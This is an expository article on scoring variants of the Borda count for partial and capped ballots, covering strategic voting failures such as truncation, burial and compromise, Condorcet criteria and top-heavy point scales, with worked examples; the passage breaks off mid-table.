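# Borda counts on incomplete ballots: how the scoring variants differ and how each can be manipulated

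## The Borda count, incomplete ballots and the failures to look for

The Borda count is a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates, each rank earns a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. With m candidates, a first place is worth m−1 points, a second place m−2, and so on down to 0 for last place. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer who proposed it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770 and published it in 1784, though Nicholas of Cusa had described the same method in the fifteenth century. Slovenia elects two members of parliament this way, and *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) lists closely related rules used in Nauru's parliamentary elections and in American sports awards.

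Borda wanted to replace plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. In *On elections by ballot*, he imagined 21 voters, of whom 8 put A first, 7 put B first and 6 put C first. A wins the plurality vote, but the other 13 voters all put A last, so either B or C would have beaten A by 13 votes to 8 in a two-way race. If candidates instead earn more points the higher each voter ranks them, C comes first and A last.

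Three voters and four candidates are enough to show how the count works and where it can go wrong.

| Voters | 1st (3 points) | 2nd (2 points) | 3rd (1 point) | 4th (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | B | C | D | A |

B wins with 7 points to A's 6, while C gets 4 and D gets 1. A loses despite being first on two of the three ballots. Borda proved that a candidate's total equals the votes that candidate would get in separate two-way contests against everyone else, since the points on each ballot equal the number of candidates ranked below. A's 6 points are 2 votes against each of B, C and D. B's 7 points are 1 vote against A, 3 against C and 3 against D. A would win every contest by 2 to 1, but B has the higher total because B would beat C and D unanimously and lose to A by only one vote.

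### Only the gaps between candidates matter

Adding the same number of points to every candidate on a ballot raises all their totals equally, so the order of the candidates doesn't change. The number added can differ from ballot to ballot. Borda gave last place a points and each higher place b points more than the one below it, and observed that the two quantities "can be any that one will wish". He then set both to 1, so his scale for three candidates was 3, 2, 1, where a modern count would use 2, 1, 0.

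Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) note in *The Borda class* that multiplying the scores by a positive factor, like shifting them, doesn't change the rule. But the factor, unlike the shift, has to be the same for every voter, because doubling the points on one ballot has the same effect as counting that ballot twice.

A ballot's effect therefore depends on the differences between the scores it gives. In the three-voter election, the two A, B, C, D ballots each put A ahead of B by 1 point, and the single B, C, D, A ballot puts B ahead of A by 3, so B wins by 1 point. An A supporter could help A against B by widening the gap on their own ballot from 1 point to as many as 3.

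### Partial and capped ballots

So far every voter has ranked every candidate, but in real elections many do not. A ballot is partial if the voter chose to stop early, and capped if the rules set the limit. In Minneapolis, for example, voters in city council elections may rank at most three candidates, however many are standing. Fox and Bruyns use "truncated" only for capped ballots, whereas *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) uses it for both kinds and refers to capping as forced truncation. The distinction between partial and capped ballots matters to anyone judging a count, because a voter who chose to stop at three may have been acting strategically, while a voter limited to three may have had a sincere fourth preference that the ballot could not record.

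Voters also leave candidates unranked for non-strategic reasons. Terzopoulou and Endriss give the example of an election with hundreds of candidates from many parties, where a voter may know only a few well enough to rank. The voter may be indifferent among the rest or may never have compared them. Either way, the usual convention is to place all unranked candidates below all ranked ones. If k is the number of candidates a voter ranks, a complete ballot has k = m. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), like much of the literature, calls a ballot with k = 1 a bullet vote.

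An election authority can refuse to count incomplete ballots, as happens in some Australian elections. If it accepts them, it must decide how many points to give unranked candidates. The simplest choice is 0, but there are others, and the choice affects the gaps in points between ranked and unranked candidates. Adding a constant to the points is harmless only if every candidate receives it, and on a partial ballot the unranked candidates may not. Emerson (2013), in *The original Borda count and partial voting*, points out that scales running from m to 1 and from m−1 to 0 always agree on full ballots but may give considerably different outcomes when some voters leave candidates unranked.

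The choice of scale can decide whether a bullet vote, which ranks only one candidate, succeeds, as an example in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) shows. One ballot reads a, b, p, another reads b, a, p, and a third voter wants p to win. On a 3, 2, 1 scale where unranked candidates get nothing, the third voter can cast a bullet vote for p, which leaves all three candidates on 5 points and lets p win on a tie-break. A complete ballot could not do this, because it would give a or b at least 2 more points. On a 2, 1, 0 scale the bullet vote also fails, because p finishes with 2 points and a and b with 3 each.

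### Condorcet winners and losers

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in head-to-head majority comparisons. A Condorcet loser is one who loses to every other candidate. In the three-voter election, A is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others 2 to 1, and D is the Condorcet loser. Fox and Bruyns call it a Condorcet winner failure when a Condorcet winner exists but the rule elects someone else, as it does here by electing B. A Condorcet loser failure occurs when the rule elects the Condorcet loser. The terms are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, who thought head-to-head majorities were the better guide to what voters want.

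Barnett's *The French Connection* sets out an example from Condorcet with 81 voters. A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, but B wins the Borda count. A and B each have 11 last places, and B has 39 first places to A's 31, so B wins on any scale that gives more points for a first place than for a second.

Testing for these failures on partial ballots requires one more convention, for how to compare two candidates when a ballot leaves one or both unranked. Fox and Bruyns count a ranked candidate as preferred to every unranked one, and they leave a ballot out of the comparison between two candidates if it ranks neither. A candidate may therefore win a head-to-head comparison with the support of well under half of all voters.

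### Truncation, burial and compromise

A Condorcet failure can be seen in the ballots as cast. The other failures depend on how the result would change if some voters filled in their ballots differently, and the small election is vulnerable to two of them. The table shows the totals when one of the two A supporters changes their ballot and unranked candidates score 0.

| Ballot of one A supporter | A | B | C | D | Winner |
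|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (sincere) | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | B |
| A only | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | A |
| A, C, D, B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | A |

The second line is a truncation failure, in which some voters could get a winner they prefer by leaving off the lower part of their true ranking. The bullet vote leaves A's total unchanged but takes 2 points from B. This widens the gap between them on that ballot from 1 point to 3, which is enough to change the winner.

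The third line is burial, which means ranking a strong rival below their sincere position to help a preferred candidate. It can lower B's score as much as truncation does. A voter who truncates withholds information but leaves only sincere comparisons on the ballot, whereas a voter who buries B falsely ranks C and D above B and gives them the points taken from B. If both A supporters cast bullet votes, A wins with 6 points to B's 3. If both vote A, C, D, B, then C rises to 6 points and ties with A, though none of the three voters ranks C first. If only one supporter buries B, by voting A, C, B, D, then A still only ties, this time with B.

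Fox and Bruyns define a compromise failure as a case where some voters prefer A to B and B to the actual winner C, and could make B win by moving B to the top of their ballots. For example, if two voters rank A, B, C and three rank C, B, A, with 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, C wins with 6 points, B has 5 and A has 4. If the two A supporters put B first, B beats C by 7 to 6, and they get their second choice instead of their last. If only one of them did this, B and C would tie at 6.

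These two voters have no other way to improve their result. They already rank C last, so they cannot bury C any deeper, and leaving B off their ballots would hurt the only candidate who can stop C. Their compromise defeats the Condorcet winner, since C beats each rival head-to-head and is the first choice of three voters in five. A, whom they abandon, is the Condorcet loser. A successful compromise can therefore overturn a majority, even though it may look like sensible coalition-building to the voters who make it.

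Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, study the same move under its other common name, favorite betrayal. Their test is strict because the voter may change the ballot only by swapping the favorite with one other candidate. All nine rules they examined for electing committees fail this test, one of them only through a tie.

### A failure is a possibility

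An election has a truncation, burial or compromise failure if a group of voters could have profited by voting differently, whether or not anyone tried. "Manipulation" is equally neutral in this literature. *Barriers to manipulation in voting* uses it as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, suggests that such a failure can be understood before the election as a weakness that strategic voters might exploit, and afterwards as a source of regret for people who voted sincerely and then learn that they could have done better. That regret may reduce the legitimacy of the result.

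How much to worry about manipulation is a matter of judgment. The formal definition in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) assumes a manipulator who knows every other ballot, which no voter in a public election does. Fox and Bruyns add that large groups would find it hard to coordinate. But the bullet vote in the three-voter election took only one person and little skill, and according to the *Lecture Notes*, the French Academy of Sciences abandoned Borda's rule because it could be manipulated.

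Switching to another rule does not remove the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, and lets at least three candidates win, either makes one voter a dictator or is open to manipulation. The remaining question is which kinds of manipulation each rule allows, and how often.

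The complete-ballot Borda count does badly on the second point. Durand models an electorate in which each voter adopts one common ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Every standard rule has a threshold value of θ. In a large electorate, some group can almost always profit from manipulation if θ is below the threshold, and almost never if θ is above it. For Borda the threshold is (m−2)/(m+1) with m candidates, which is 1/4 with three candidates and 1/2 with five, and approaches 1 as candidates are added. For plurality it is 1/7 with three candidates, 3/13 with five, and never more than 1/3. With five candidates, Borda therefore needs about twice as much agreement among voters as plurality does to be safe from manipulation. The model is crude, but it put most of the rules in the right order when Durand checked it against Netflix film ratings and real ranked elections.

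However, Durand filled in the incomplete rankings at random before counting, so these figures cannot be used to compare ways of scoring unranked candidates. Lieberman and Jones compare two of these ways, using examples in which five candidates compete for two seats and the two highest Borda totals win. In the first example, unranked candidates score 0. A voter's sincere ballot reads a, b, c, and the seats go to b with 13 points and c with 12, ahead of a with 11. If the voter leaves c off, c drops to 10 and a wins a seat. In the second example, each unranked candidate scores as if ranked in the next place on the ballot. The voter sincerely ranks only a and b, and the seats go to b with 12 points and e with 11, ahead of a with 10. If the voter adds c, d and e in that order, e drops to 9 and a wins a seat. Lieberman and Jones prove that adding names at the bottom of a ballot can never help a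 candidate already on it under the first scoring rule, and can never harm one under the second.

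## Scoring the candidates a voter leaves unranked

A voter who ranks k of the m candidates does not say which candidates should get the remaining Borda scores, which run from m−k−1 points down to 0. Pessimistic Borda gives every unranked candidate the lowest of these scores, optimistic Borda gives each of them the highest, and averaged Borda gives each of them the mean, (m−k−1)/2. The modified Borda count (MBC) gives 1 point to the last candidate the voter ranks, 2 to the one above, and so on up to k for the first choice. Untreated Borda (BCU) works like pessimistic Borda but gives each ranked candidate 1 point more.

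The table applies each formula to a ballot that ranks A first and B second in a field of five, so m is 5 and k is 2.

| Rule | Ranked candidates | Unranked candidates | A | B | C, D, E (each) | B's lead over C, D, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | m−1, ..., m−k | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Untreated (BCU) | m, ..., m−k+1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Averaged | m−1, ..., m−k | (m−k−1)/2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
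| Optimistic | m−1, ..., m−k | m−k−1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Modified (MBC) | k, ..., 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All five rules put A 1 point ahead of B, so they differ only in how far they put B ahead of C, D and E. That gap is m−k points under pessimistic Borda, m−k+1 under BCU and (m−k+1)/2 under averaged Borda. Under the optimistic and modified rules it is always 1. With ten candidates, a bullet vote puts its one candidate 9 points ahead of everyone else under pessimistic Borda, 10 under BCU, 5 under averaged Borda and 1 under the MBC.

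### Optimistic Borda and the MBC are the same rule

The last two rows of the table give different scores but the same gaps between candidates. The gaps match on every ballot because subtracting m−k−1 from each optimistic score gives the MBC score. The first choice goes from m−1 to k, the last ranked candidate from m−k to 1, and the unranked candidates from m−k−1 to 0. In the example, m−k−1 is 2, so 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 becomes 2, 1, 0, 0, 0. On a complete ballot, m−k−1 is −1, so the subtraction adds a point to each score and turns m−1, ..., 0 into m, ..., 1.

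The amount subtracted varies from ballot to ballot, but every candidate on a given ballot loses the same amount. The two rules therefore produce the same winner and margins from any set of ballots, and anything proved about one holds for the other. An election authority can choose whichever is easier to explain. The Irish Green Party elects its chair with the modified form, according to *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*.

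### Names that conflict

Authors have given each of these rules several names.

| Rule | Other names |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic Borda | round up, truncated Borda |
| Averaged Borda | average score, averaged Borda count (ABC), bucket averaging, partial Borda count, tournament Borda |
| Optimistic Borda, MBC | round down, modified Borda |

The terms "round up", "round down" and "average score" come from *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, and "ABC" comes from Fox and Bruyns. Terzopoulou and Endriss trace "truncated Borda" and "bucket averaging" to earlier work by Ackerman and colleagues. "Partial Borda count" comes from *A Borda count for partially ordered ballots* (Cullinan, Hsiao and Polett, 2014), which extends the averaged rule to any ballot that leaves some candidates uncompared, wherever they appear on it.

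"Tournament" often means the averaged rule, but *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) uses "tournament-style" for a scale that gives three listed items 2, 1 and 0 points and unlisted items none.

The most consequential disagreement is over the MBC's own scores. The political scientist Iain McLean, who supports the rule, gives them as k−1, k−2, ..., 0 in *Majority voting can be a catalyst for populism*, while other authors give k, k−1, ..., 1. If unranked candidates also get 0, the last candidate a voter ranks gets the same score as those left off, and a bullet vote has no effect. McLean's scores therefore produce a different rule, which Terzopoulou and Endriss call "shortsighted Borda". They consider it better suited to ballots on which a blank means that the voter has no view of how a candidate compares with the ranked ones.

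Anyone interpreting election rules can tell the variants apart without their names by working out how many points a bullet vote puts its candidate ahead of each rival. With five candidates, the lead is 5 points under BCU, 4 under pessimistic Borda, 2.5 under averaged Borda, 1 under the MBC and 0 under McLean's version.

### Why a blank must not cost more than last place

Fox and Bruyns treat BCU and pessimistic Borda as the same rule. On most partial ballots they differ by only a single point, but that point can decide an election. A voter who ranks four of five candidates expresses the same order as one who also ranks the fifth, because the remaining candidate can only come last. The two ballots have the same effect under the pessimistic, averaged and modified rules. Under BCU, the complete ballot gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and the incomplete one gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 0, so leaving the last candidate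 unranked puts that candidate one point further behind each of the others.

With two candidates, every bullet vote is a ballot of this kind. Fox and Bruyns recounted a 2018 council race in San Leandro, California, between Aguilar and Thomas. Under BCU, which gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second place and 0 for a blank, Thomas wins by 30,286 points to 30,226, although Aguilar won in any ordinary sense, with 11,902 first preferences to Thomas's 11,358. Of Aguilar's supporters, 7,570 ranked Thomas second and 4,332 ranked nobody else, while 6,422 of Thomas's supporters ranked Aguilar second and 4,936 ranked nobody else.

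Each complete ballot puts its first choice 1 point ahead, and Aguilar is first on 1,148 more of these than Thomas. Each bullet vote puts its candidate 2 points ahead, and Thomas has 604 more of these than Aguilar, worth 1,208 points. (Fox and Bruyns give 602 and 1,204, but their own ballot counts yield 604 and 1,208.) Thomas finishes 60 points ahead because fewer of Thomas's supporters filled in a second choice, which could add no information about their preferences.

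If last place is worth 0, every ballot has a gap of 1 point and Aguilar wins by 11,902 to 11,358. Keeping the 2, 1 scale and giving an unranked candidate 1 point has the same effect. The MBC also gives 1 point for last place on a complete ballot and 0 for a blank, but the gap stays the same because writing in the last name also raises every other candidate on the ballot by a point. In San Leandro the MBC totals would be 25,894 for Aguilar and 25,350 for Thomas, the same margin of 544 as in the first preferences. A scale is faulty if writing in the one remaining name changes a gap.

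### Point totals and the weight of a short ballot

Fox and Bruyns object that both BCU and the MBC give some voters less weight than others. With five candidates, a complete ballot gives a total of 15 points, while a ballot that ranks three candidates gives 12 under BCU and 6 under the MBC. They consider this undemocratic and prefer averaged Borda, under which every ballot gives 15.

However, a ballot's total points cannot measure its weight, because the two forms of the MBC lead to opposite conclusions. In the modified form, a bullet vote gives 1 point in total and a complete ballot gives 15. In the optimistic form, a bullet vote gives 16 points, with 4 for the first choice and 3 for each of the other four candidates, and a complete ballot gives only 10. By this measure, the bullet voter is badly under-represented in the modified form and over-represented in the optimistic form, although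 the effect on the result is identical because the first choice gains a one-point lead over every other candidate in both.

The gaps between candidates' scores are a more reliable measure. The table compares the points a ballot gives out with its first choice's average lead over the other four candidates. It uses Fox and Bruyns's scale, where last place is worth 1, for every rule except the optimistic one.

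| Rule | Points from a ballot ranking 1 / 3 / 5 | First choice's average lead, ranking 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified (MBC) | 1 / 6 / 15 | 1 / 2.25 / 2.5 |
| Optimistic | 16 / 11 / 10 | 1 / 2.25 / 2.5 |
| Averaged | 15 / 15 / 15 | 2.5 / 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Untreated (BCU) | 5 / 12 / 15 | 5 / 3.25 / 2.5 |

Under BCU, the complaint is backwards. A short ballot gives out fewer points but helps its first choice more than a complete ballot does, and a bullet vote helps it twice as much as a complete ballot. Under the MBC, a short ballot does help its first choice less, but the complaint exaggerates the difference. A ballot that ranks three of the five candidates gives out only two-fifths as many points as a complete ballot, but its first choice gets nine-tenths of the average lead over the other candidates. Averaged Borda treats ballots of every length equally by this measure, because the first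 choice's score and the ballot's total are both fixed, so the average for the other candidates is fixed too.

There is still a sound objection to the MBC, which is that a bullet vote can count for less than a complete ballot between two candidates. Suppose X and Y are the two contenders in a field of five. A voter who ranks X first and Y last puts X 4 points ahead of Y, while a bullet vote for Y puts Y only 1 point ahead of X. It therefore takes four bullet votes for Y to cancel that one complete ballot, whereas under pessimistic Borda it would take one. A bullet voter gives up 3 points out of 4 against a rival they would have ranked last, but nothing against one they would have ranked second, because that gap would be 1 point anyway.

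Peter Emerson, who runs a Northern Irish think-tank that promotes the Borda rule, regards this as the purpose of the MBC. *Democracy is for everybody, not just a majority* (Emerson 2026) argues that voters should have a reason to rank candidates from outside their own camp. In Northern Ireland, supporters of the Democratic Unionist Party and of Sinn Féin tend not to vote across the party divide, and Emerson thinks a count that gives full points to a short ballot lets them continue to do so. Under the MBC, when a voter adds a candidate at the bottom of their ranking, their favourite's lead stays the same over that candidate and everyone already ranked, and grows by 1 point over everyone still unranked. Emerson is therefore right that lower preferences never harm the first. McLean agrees that the rule gives voters the right incentive, though he doubts other parts of Emerson's programme.

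Voters with no further preferences have the same incentive to complete their ballots. Fox and Bruyns note that more than a tenth of the elections they studied had over eight candidates, and that the 2021 mayoral ballot in Easthampton, Massachusetts, may have had as many as 66. Few voters could rank that many candidates sincerely. Under the MBC, a voter who filled the lower places at random would still gain the full lead for their favourite, and would also give points to candidates they knew nothing about. In a field of 66, one complete ballot with X first and Y last would outweigh 64 bullet votes for Y. Emerson's argument is much stronger for a committee choosing among five options, where every member can learn about each one.

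### What Borda intended

Emerson credits the MBC to Borda himself. On Emerson's reading, Borda gave 1 point to the last preference a voter cast, so a voter who named two candidates gave them 2 points and 1 point. Giving a first place the full m or m−1 points regardless of ballot length would then be a later departure from Borda's design. McLean disagrees and holds that Borda's original proposal did not allow short ballots at all.

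On complete ballots, a voter's last preference is also last place, so Borda's formula fits both readings. But McLean's reading fits better with Borda's remark that a, the points for last place, and b, the step between places, could be any numbers, because that is true only if every voter ranks everyone. If voters can stop early and unranked candidates get nothing, the choice of a matters. Setting a to 1 produces the MBC, setting it to 0 makes a bullet vote worthless, and setting it to 10 puts the last ranked candidate 10 points above the unranked ones while each step between ranks is still worth b.

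The historical question matters little in deciding whether to use the rule. McLean, who rejects Emerson's history, still calls the MBC "a distinct improvement". He adds that it breaks the connection Borda found between a candidate's points and the votes the candidate would receive in two-way contests.

### Votes for and votes against

On a complete ballot, every candidate is either above or below each of the other m−1 candidates, so counting how many are below a candidate gives the same result as counting how many are above and favoring the lowest number. On a partial ballot, the unranked candidates are neither above nor below one another, so the two counts can give different results. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that pessimistic Borda scores a candidate by the number below it, optimistic Borda subtracts a point for each candidate above it, and averaged Borda uses the number below minus the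 number above.

Over all ballots, pessimistic Borda therefore elects the candidate with the most votes in two-way contests, the MBC elects the one with the fewest votes against, and averaged Borda elects the one with the largest surplus of votes for over votes against. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example with three ballots in which the rules produce different results. One voter ranks a and then b, another ranks only b, and the third ranks all four candidates c, d, a, b.

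| Candidate | Votes for | Votes against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| b | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| d | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Pessimistic Borda elects b, the MBC has a and c tied, and averaged Borda has a and b tied.

Terzopoulou and Endriss find that the choice of scoring rule usually doesn't depend on whether a blank means indifference or a failure to compare. The three scores just described stay the same under either meaning. The meaning matters only if a candidate earns a point for every candidate it is ranked level with or above. In that case, blanks that mean indifference lead to the optimistic rule, and blanks that mean no comparison lead to the pessimistic one.

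### The property that singles out each rule

Terzopoulou and Endriss also ask which general principles would commit an election authority to each rule. They start with conditions that all three satisfy. The count must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. If two groups voting separately would share any winners, the combined electorate must elect those winners. A large enough group must be able to outweigh any other, and moving a candidate up a ballot must help that candidate.

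A further condition, top-cancellation, makes the steps between consecutive ranked candidates equal. It says that if every voter ranks the same group of candidates above all others, and every two-way contest within the group is a tie, then the members of the group must all win or all lose. For example, one ballot might rank A, B, C and leave D and E blank, while a second, complete ballot reads C, B, A, D, E. Every contest among A, B and C is tied at one vote each, so their totals must be equal. The complete ballot gives A 2 points, B 3 and C 4, so the partial ballot must put A exactly 1 point above B, and B exactly 1 point above C.

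These conditions fix every score except the one for unranked candidates, which must only be lower than the score of the last ranked candidate. Terzopoulou and Endriss call the resulting family of rules the Borda class. BCU is not in this class, because leaving last place blank changes a ballot's effect without changing the order it expresses. One extra condition is enough to single out each rule within the class.

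Bot-indifference singles out pessimistic Borda. It requires that an unranked candidate's chances not depend on how many others are unranked. If a voter extends the ballot A, B to A, B, C, only D and E remain unranked. Under pessimistic Borda they still get 0 points, so nothing changes for them unless C becomes a winner. Under averaged Borda each falls from 1 point to 0.5, and under optimistic Borda from 2 to 1.

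Dom-power selects optimistic Borda, and therefore the MBC. It concerns the effect of the same change on A and B. Both were above C when C was unranked and still are, so neither has gained or lost support against C. The change should therefore not affect whether A or B wins. Optimistic Borda gives C 2 points before and after the change, but pessimistic Borda raises C from 0 to 2, so C may overtake A even though the voter preferred A to C all along.

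Terzopoulou and Endriss state dom-power without exceptions, but optimistic Borda satisfies it only when the candidates who remain unranked are out of contention. Suppose that one of two voters ranks only A and the other ranks C, B, A. Under the MBC, C wins with 3 points, while A and B get 2 each. If the first voter now adds B in second place, all three candidates tie at 3. A moves from losing to sharing first place, even though neither voter has changed how they rank A against any other candidate. Emerson values this reward for fuller ranking, but dom-power as written rules it out. The proof that no other rule in the class satisfies dom-power still holds, because it relies on elections in which only two candidates are in contention.

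Full cancellation requires the whole election to be a tie if every two-way contest is a tie. This requirement singles out averaged Borda. Suppose two voters cast bullet votes, ranking only A, while a third ranks B, C, A and a fourth ranks C, B, A. A ties with B and with C at two votes each, and B ties with C at one each. Pessimistic Borda still elects A, with 4 points to 3 for each rival, because it creates the widest gap between the ranked and unranked candidates on a bullet vote. The MBC puts B and C ahead, with 5 points each to A's 4, because it creates the narrowest gap. Averaged Borda gives all three candidates 4 points. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that it is the only rule that satisfies full cancellation while also treating candidates alike, combining groups of voters consistently and letting a candidate benefit from moving up a ballot.

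## Choosing the point scale and the length of the ballot

The rules compared so far all put consecutive ranked candidates 1 point apart. An election authority can instead choose a top-heavy scale, whose steps are larger near the top, or let voters rank only a few candidates. Both choices reduce the influence of lower preferences, but in different ways and with different drawbacks.

### The main top-heavy scales

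The Dowdall scale, which Nauru uses, gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Fox and Bruyns propose two other scales, both of which give 1 point for last place. On their exponential scale, the score doubles with each place up the ballot, so place i is worth 2^(m−i) points. On their quadratic scale, the gap between adjacent places grows by 1 point with each place up the ballot, so place i is worth 1 + (m−i)(m−i+1)/2 points. Baseball's award voters rank ten players for 14, 9, 8, ..., 1 points, which is the ordinary Borda scale with 4 extra points for a first place.

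The simplest way to compare scales is to divide the point gap between first and second place by the gap between first and last. The table does this for six candidates.

| Scale | Points | First-to-second gap | First-to-last range | Gap as share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Quadratic | 16, 11, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| Exponential | 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 16 | 31 | 52% |
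| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 60% |

Multiplying the Dowdall scores by 60 and subtracting 9 gives 51, 21, 11, 6, 3, and 1. These scores produce the same winners and are easier to compare with the exponential scale.

The gap between first and second place, as a share of the full point range, is 1/(m−1) for Borda and 2/m for the quadratic scale, where m is the number of candidates, so it shrinks under both as candidates are added. With 20 candidates it is 5% for Borda and 10% for the quadratic scale, but still 50% for the exponential scale and 53% for Dowdall. An authority that adopts the quadratic scale to protect first preferences will get much less protection when there are many candidates. Baseball's ten-place scale has a gap of 38%, compared with 11% for Borda over ten places.

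With three candidates, a single number describes any scale. Subtracting the last-place score and dividing by the range turns the points into 1, λ, 0, where λ is the value of a second place as a fraction of a first place. Borda's 2, 1, 0 gives λ = 1/2. The exponential and quadratic scales are both 4, 2, 1 for three candidates. Subtracting 1 leaves 3, 1, 0, so λ = 1/3. Dowdall gives λ = 1/4, and plurality voting, the extreme case, gives λ = 0.

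### How large a majority is safe

Fox and Bruyns give two reasons for using a top-heavy scale. They argue that a voter's choice between their top two candidates matters more than their choice between any lower-ranked pair, and that a larger point gap between first and second place makes a candidate with a majority of first places less likely to lose.

The second reason is arithmetic. Suppose that every ballot is complete and that A is first on a fraction p of them. The worst case for A is a single rival, B, who is second on all of those ballots and first on all the others, with A last. Let g be the gap between first and second place as a share of the range from first to last. A gains g over B on each ballot where A is first and loses the whole range on each of the others, so A is certain to win only if p is greater than 1/(1+g). With six candidates, that threshold is 83% of first places under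 Borda, 75% on the quadratic scale, 66% on the exponential scale and 62.5% under Dowdall.

With three candidates, a candidate is certain to win only with more than 2/3 of first places under Borda, 3/5 under the exponential and quadratic scales, and 4/7 under Dowdall. In an example from Fox and Bruyns, four voters rank A, B, C and three rank B, C, A. A has 57% of first places but loses on the exponential scale by 20 points to 19. Under Dowdall, A and B tie at 5 points each. Top-heavy scales make it harder for a majority favourite to lose, but only plurality guarantees that the favourite wins.

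The first reason is weaker because it assumes how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, which a ranking doesn't show. A voter may like their top two candidates almost equally and strongly oppose the third. A scale with a large gap between first and second place exaggerates that voter's preference between the top two and understates their opposition to the third.

### The return of the majority loser

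Borda originally objected to plurality because it could elect a candidate whom most voters ranked last. His own scale can't do this when every ballot is complete, but top-heavy scales can, as Fox and Bruyns show with a 15-voter example.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

Eight of the 15 voters put A last, and A would lose to either rival by 8 votes to 7. But on the 4, 2, 1 scale, A wins with 36 points to 35 for B and 34 for C. On a 1, λ, 0 scale, A gets 7 points, B gets 4 + 8λ and C gets 4 + 7λ, so A wins whenever λ is below 3/8. This includes the exponential, quadratic and Dowdall scales. Under Borda, B wins. Fox and Bruyns add that any scale whose steps keep growing toward the top can fail in this way if there are enough voters.

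If the same 15 voters all reverse their rankings, A still wins on the 4, 2, 1 scale, with 39 points to 34 for C and 32 for B. The count therefore picks A as the best candidate when voters rank from best to worst, and as the worst when they rank from worst to best. Borda avoids this on complete ballots because reversing every ballot reverses the order of the totals.

*How should we score athletes and candidates* (2019) studies these properties for geometric scales, on which each step is a fixed multiple, p, of the step below. Borda has p = 1 and the exponential scale has p = 2. A geometric scale can put a majority loser first if and only if p is greater than 1. Scoring the reversed ballots with p gives the reverse of the result that the original ballots give with 1/p, so p = 1 is the only value at which reversing every ballot always reverses the result.

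An advantage of geometric scales over the quadratic one is that a candidate whom everybody ranks last cannot affect the contest among the others. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, joins the 15-voter election and every voter puts D last. The exponential scores for the other three places become 8, 4, 2, double what they were, and A still wins. The quadratic scores become 7, 4, 2, which are not in the same proportion as 4, 2, 1, and B now wins with 66 points to A's 65, although no voter has changed their ranking of A, B and C. Dowdall also avoids this problem, since its first three scores are the same however many candidates stand.

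### Compromise gains power and burial loses it

A voter who compromises by ranking their second choice first raises that candidate's score by the gap between first and second place. A voter who buries their second choice by ranking it last lowers that candidate's score by the gap between second and last place. The two gaps add up to the full range of points between first and last place, so any scale that weakens one tactic strengthens the other.

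With six candidates under Borda, a second choice gains 20% of the gap between first-place and last-place points when a voter moves it to first, and loses 80% when the voter buries it in last place. The gain and loss are 33% and 67% on the quadratic scale, 52% and 48% on the exponential scale, and 60% and 40% under Dowdall. An authority that mainly fears burial therefore has a reason to prefer a steep scale, while one that wants voters to put their true favourite first has a reason to avoid it. When Fox and Bruyns recounted American elections, both of their steep scales had more compromise failures and fewer truncation failures than averaged Borda.

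### Unranked candidates on a top-heavy scale

Every scale also needs a rule for scoring unranked candidates. The methods described for Borda also apply to other scales, with one important exception. The table shows the exponential-scale scores for a ballot that ranks two of six candidates.

| Treatment of unranked candidates | 1st | 2nd | Each unranked candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-place score (pessimistic) | 32 | 16 | 1 |
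| Average of the remaining scores | 32 | 16 | 3.75 |
| Next available score (optimistic) | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Count up from the last name (modified) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Fox and Bruyns use the averaged treatment for both of their scales. On the quadratic scale, the same ballot gives 16 points to the first choice, 11 to the second and 3.5 to each of the others.

The optimistic and modified treatments are the same rule under Borda because all the steps are equal, but they differ greatly under the exponential scale. The optimistic treatment puts the first choice 16 points ahead of the second, as a complete ballot does, while the modified treatment puts it only 1 point ahead. Combining the MBC's method with the exponential scale would therefore give short ballots almost no effect, even on the choice between the candidates they rank.

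A scale that gives last place more than 0 points and blanks 0 has the same fault as BCU. With two candidates, the Dowdall, exponential and quadratic scales all make first place worth twice as much as last place, as BCU does. With blanks at 0, all three would therefore also have elected Thomas in San Leandro.

### What a cap does to the count

The usual reason for a cap is that ranking many candidates is hard. Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, mention a common belief that a voter can rank at most five to nine candidates. A cap of m−1 loses no information under any rule that treats a single blank as last place. Any lower cap does lose information, and the scoring rule determines how the count handles the missing rankings.

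Suppose ten candidates stand and each voter ranks three.

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Each of the other seven | Third choice's lead over an unranked candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
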